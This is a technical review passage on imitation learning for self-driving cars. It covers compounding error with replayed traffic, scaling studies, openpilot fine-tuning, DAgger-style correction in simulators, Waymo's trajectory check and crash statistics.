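### Why replayed traffic misleads

In a simple closed-loop test, the policy drives one car while every other road user repeats its recorded movements. Suppose a human driver stopped at a junction and the car behind stopped 5 metres back. If the policy stops 15 metres earlier than the human did, the replayed car drives through it, whereas a real driver would have braked. Replay can also make a policy look better than it is. If a recorded driver slowed to let the human merge, the gap appears for the policy too, even if the policy does nothing to signal a merge.

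Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, ran into this problem when they adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They tried making the car stop exactly where the human driver had, for exactly as long. The score did not clearly improve, partly because when the car stopped on time but set off slightly late, a replayed vehicle hit it from behind.

Replay also leaves the learner without correct labels. A recording shows what one person did in one place at one moment. If the policy's car is a metre to the left of the recorded car and two seconds behind it, the recorded action was a response to a different position and different traffic conditions. ALVINN could use geometry to correct for the change of position, but no geometric rule gives the right response to a cyclist who has moved.

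The recorded path can still be a useful target when the drift is small. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) trained models that predict a vehicle's path over six seconds. During training, the model carried out the first part of its prediction, predicted again from where it ended up, and learned to return to the recorded path. The researchers prevented training from changing an earlier prediction to make a later one easier. Without that restriction, the model did worse at replanning rates other than the one used in training.

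Yadav and colleagues' comparison shows compounding error clearly. On one dataset, a conventionally trained model left the road in 1.0% of cases when it planned all six seconds at once, and in 5.7% when it replanned every half second from its own position. Collisions rose from 3.0% to 4.0%. Training the model on its own predictions made almost no difference when it planned only once. With frequent replanning, this training reduced collisions by 17% to 35% and off-road driving by 10% to 67% across three datasets. In these tests, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, which the researchers acknowledge is the larger approximation in their method. They also tried simulating the other vehicles with the same model, but those vehicles mostly repeated their recorded paths.

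A reactive simulator needs a model of how other drivers behave. Researchers usually train this model by imitation too, so its errors also compound. *Apollo World* (2026) addresses this by feeding the traffic model its own predicted positions during training and comparing the result with recorded motion over several steps.

### Waymo's evidence that scale helps

If a small prediction error can lead to a crash, more data and larger models might improve open-loop scores without improving driving. Some results support that worry. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that open-loop and closed-loop results respond differently to more data. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) found that a policy's plans lay closer to the human path in simulated runs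 that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in runs it completed (2.0 metres).

The two groups of runs took the car to different places, so that comparison alone proves little. In a more controlled comparison, Zhang and colleagues smoothed the middle of each plan but kept its end point, so that the car's controller could follow it more easily. This changed the average distance from the human path by only 3 centimetres but raised the policy's driving score from 23.1 to 39.6. Part of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results therefore comes from plans that a car can't follow smoothly, a problem that average distance barely measures.

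Baniodeh and colleagues got a more encouraging result by changing only scale. They trained 84 models of one design, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on seven computing budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. Each model used five seconds of recorded movement to predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users. The models chose among a fixed set of small movements instead of predicting exact positions, a choice the researchers suspect may reduce compounding error.

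Before the driving tests, each model was briefly trained further to plan for one car along a given route. The policy then drove in simulated scenes of 30 seconds. It replanned ten times a second, each time generating 128 possible paths and following one that was typical of the group and made good progress. Some of the surrounding traffic was replayed, and some was controlled by models trained by imitation that could react.

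Prediction error and the number of failed scenes both fell as compute increased. With a larger compute budget, it was best to increase model size about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data, measured by their growth exponents. The best driving model for a given budget was still only about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model for the same budget, which makes such driving models practical to run in a car.

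This study counted a scene as a failure if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. A failure was therefore not always dangerous, and the count partly measures resemblance to the human. Baniodeh and colleagues also used the same simulated scenes to tune how assertively each policy drove and to count its failures. They caution that their range of computing budgets is too narrow to establish a law for closed-loop results. Their curves also flatten towards a level that more computing may not improve, perhaps because the models received only basic information about each scene.

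Other studies find diminishing returns from more data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimates that a model trained on 8,192 hours of driving data would need about 4,000 more hours to reduce the error in its predicted end point by 1%, and about 29,000 more to reduce it by 3%. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that closed-loop results for behaviour cloning improved with more data but approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes.

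### The openpilot study and longer training

Gao and colleagues' openpilot study seems to suggest the opposite. The shipped system keeps to its lane and follows the car ahead, but cannot turn at junctions. The researchers left its vision network unchanged, trained 5% of the system's parameters, and tested the result in 433 reconstructed scenes. A run scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least 4 metres from the route. Otherwise the score depended on progress, up to a maximum of 1.

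One variant tried during development was trained for longer on human recordings alone. It had the smallest open-loop error of any policy in its group, but it added more at-fault failures than any of the three other unsuccessful variants whose effects on the score were unclear. The fewest added by any of those three was three failures. The change in the overall score was too small to distinguish from chance, and most of these variants had only one training run. The result is a reason to be cautious about choosing a policy by its open-loop error, but it doesn't establish that longer training makes driving worse.

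The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Baniodeh and colleagues increased model size, data and computing together. Gao and colleagues trained a fixed model for longer on the same recordings, which can make it fit the quirks of those recordings more closely without teaching it anything about new situations. They also used different measures of success. Waymo's measure improves almost by definition when the car drives more like the human driver, while Gao and colleagues counted collisions and departures from the road separately.

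Baniodeh and colleagues have a similar explanation for why their result conflicts with earlier ones. Earlier studies usually compared models with different designs, sizes and training objectives, and any of these differences could improve one kind of score while harming the other. ChauffeurNet fits this explanation because its final version was deliberately given extra penalties that made it depart from the recordings. Open-loop error seems reasonably useful for tracking progress as one design grows, but not for choosing between designs or deciding when to stop training. Nobody has yet tested this by scaling up openpilot's training data and model in the same simulator.

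### Correction in a simulator, step by step

Recording more good driving adds few near-collisions to the training data. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) studied SimLingo, a camera-based policy trained by imitation, and found that about 80% of its failed routes in the CARLA simulator involved a collision. Dangerous situations were far more common when the policy drove than in its training data. They corrected it with a form of DAgger, in which an expert labels situations that the learner has reached. The expert is a program that receives the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator, so labelling takes no human time.

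1. SimLingo drives in the simulator until it hits something, leaves its lane or breaks a traffic rule. The expert then takes over and demonstrates a recovery.
2. The program goes back to the moments before the failure and looks for a plan that would have prevented it. It tries swerving by different amounts, combined with stopping or, at a junction, with driving at a quarter or half of the current speed.
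3. It simulates each plan for a short time, using the same steering and braking controls as the policy, and keeps one that avoids the collision without leaving the permitted lanes.
4. In a separate set of runs, the expert takes over before a crash. If full braking would be enough, SimLingo stays in control. If braking would fail but some other plan would work, the expert takes over and demonstrates it. If nothing would work, the car brakes as hard as it can.
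5. The program ignores vehicles that SimLingo's cameras can't see, and discards labels from before a crash if the vehicle responsible was out of view.
6. Training continues on about 51,000 new examples mixed with the original data, in a ratio of seven to three.

Step 4 matters because the learner can't reach the situations it needs to learn about if the expert takes over too early, and the expert can only demonstrate a crash if it takes over too late. Step 5 prevents a problem like hidden confounding in hospital records, where the expert acts on information the learner never receives.

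Zhong and colleagues compared the result with the original policy and with a version of an earlier correction method that used simpler rules for when to take over. The driving score combines distance completed with penalties for infractions.

| Test | Original SimLingo | Earlier takeover rules | RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short routes, success rate | 67.3% | 67.4% | 73.3% |
| Long routes, driving score | 22 | 36 | 45 |
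| Unfamiliar obstacles and situations, success rate | 55.0% | 58.3% | 63.0% |

The largest gain was on long routes, where small errors have the most time to accumulate. On short routes, omitting the takeovers in step 4 lowered the success rate by 7.7 percentage points, and omitting examples from before the takeovers lowered it by 5.6. The policy still failed on more than a quarter of short routes, which is far from safe. All the tests took place in CARLA, and the short simulations in step 3 assume that other vehicles do not react.

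*OPTED* (2026) reports similar gains in simulated versions of real streets. With the same training budget, training on a policy's own driving beat the alternatives, raising one policy's score from 26.5% to 41.8% and another's from 3.9% to 37.1%. It also beat a method that kept the car near the recorded path during practice, which suggests that policies benefit from being free to make their own mistakes.

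### What correction fixed in openpilot, and what it did not

Gao and colleagues also let their version of openpilot practise in reconstructed scenes. For each situation that the policy reached, a program with access to the map calculated a smooth path that returned to the lane within two to three seconds. If no comfortable path existed, the example had no target, and the only penalty was for plans that came within 30 centimetres of a road edge or another vehicle. The whole process, including five rounds of practice, took about 36 hours on a single graphics processor.

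The table shows why runs scored zero in the 433 test scenes. The last row is for the corrected policy without a programmed rule that limits speed based on the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead.

| Policy | Left the road or route | Hit a vehicle in front | Other | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 132 | 38 | 77 | 247 |
| After imitation of recordings | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
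| After practice in the simulator | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |
| After practice, without the speed rule | 19 | 76 | 8 | 103 |

Imitation alone removed more than half of the failures and raised the average score from 0.377 to 0.766. Practice then removed more than half of the remaining failures and raised the score to 0.907. But practice did not reduce collisions with vehicles in front, because the program that supplied the corrections provided labels for steering but not for slowing down. Most of the protection against those collisions came from the speed rule and from openpilot's original estimate of where the vehicle in front was.

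Artificial mistakes remained useful even after practice. Gao and colleagues found that the score fell by 0.063 when they left out examples showing the recordings from a shifted position, a technique that descends directly from Pomerleau's method. They suggest that the shifted examples cover positions around every moment of the recordings, while practice covers only the situations that an earlier policy happened to reach.

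### Giving up the offline condition without using the road

These methods abandon the strictly batch condition, which exists to protect people, but practice in a simulator endangers nobody. Relying on a simulator is easier in driving than in medicine. Engineers understand how a car responds to steering and braking, and can measure it on a test track, while models of how a patient responds to insulin are much less certain.

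The simulated behaviour of other people is the part of a driving simulator most like a patient model. A policy could learn to pull out in front of other cars because simulated drivers always brake, when a real driver might not. Testing in a second simulator gives some protection against this. After practising only in AlpaSim, Gao and colleagues' policy improved its score in HUGSIM from 0.182 to 0.460, about level with the best policies they tested there. Much of the improvement came from finishing routes on which the shipped system had stalled. Gao and colleagues did not test the policy on a road, so it is unknown how much of the gain would carry over.

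### Waymo's training loops and trajectory check

Waymo combines imitation with two training loops, described in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. In the inner loop, the driving policy practises in a simulator through reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties. The outer loop uses experience from the company's driverless journeys.

1. A separate model, called the Critic, searches records of driverless journeys for poor driving.
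2. The system generates better alternatives for those moments, and they become training data.
3. The retrained policy drives in the simulator, and the Critic checks whether it has corrected the fault.
4. The company releases the new version to its cars only after its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

The outer loop resembles DAgger run on a working taxi fleet. The main difference is that the policy passes a safety review before it collects data. Waymo says its driverless mileage now far exceeds the manual mileage it once relied on heavily.

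Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes a separate system in the car that checks every path the driving policy proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The system acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Because the check happens before the car acts, it can stop a dangerous mistake that training failed to prevent. The system needs to recognise a bad path, which is often easier than producing a good one.

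The layer also uses machine learning, so it is not a simple list of rules. If it depends on the same sensors as the policy, both could miss the same pedestrian. Neither company post gives the share of paths the layer rejects, or how often it rejects a safe one. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the system's safety depends on the layer.

### Crash records

After more than 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported that its cars have less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. Peer-reviewed research also finds fewer such crashes, but it too comes largely from the company. In 2025, Kusano and other Waymo researchers published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covered 56.7 million driverless miles. They found about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than in human benchmarks for the areas where Waymo operates.

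Serious injuries are a better basis than minor damage for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. Human drivers often don't report small collisions, while an operator with sensors on every car can record all of them. But serious crashes are rare, so the estimates are less precise. The human benchmark also has to allow for differences in streets and driving conditions.

Deaths are rarer still. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. At that rate, a fleet would average 2.4 deaths per 200 million miles, with about a 9% chance of having none. So even no deaths over that distance would be weak evidence that a fleet causes fewer deaths than average drivers do.

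The injury figures are much stronger evidence than those for learned policies in medicine or surgery, but they measure the safety of the whole service. Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and detailed street maps. The policy was also trained through practice with rewards, the trajectory check can overrule it, and the company decides where the cars operate. No published crash record compares the same fleet with and without any of these parts. The record is good evidence that a system trained partly on human driving can be safe on the road, but it can't show how safe a policy trained only by imitation would be.
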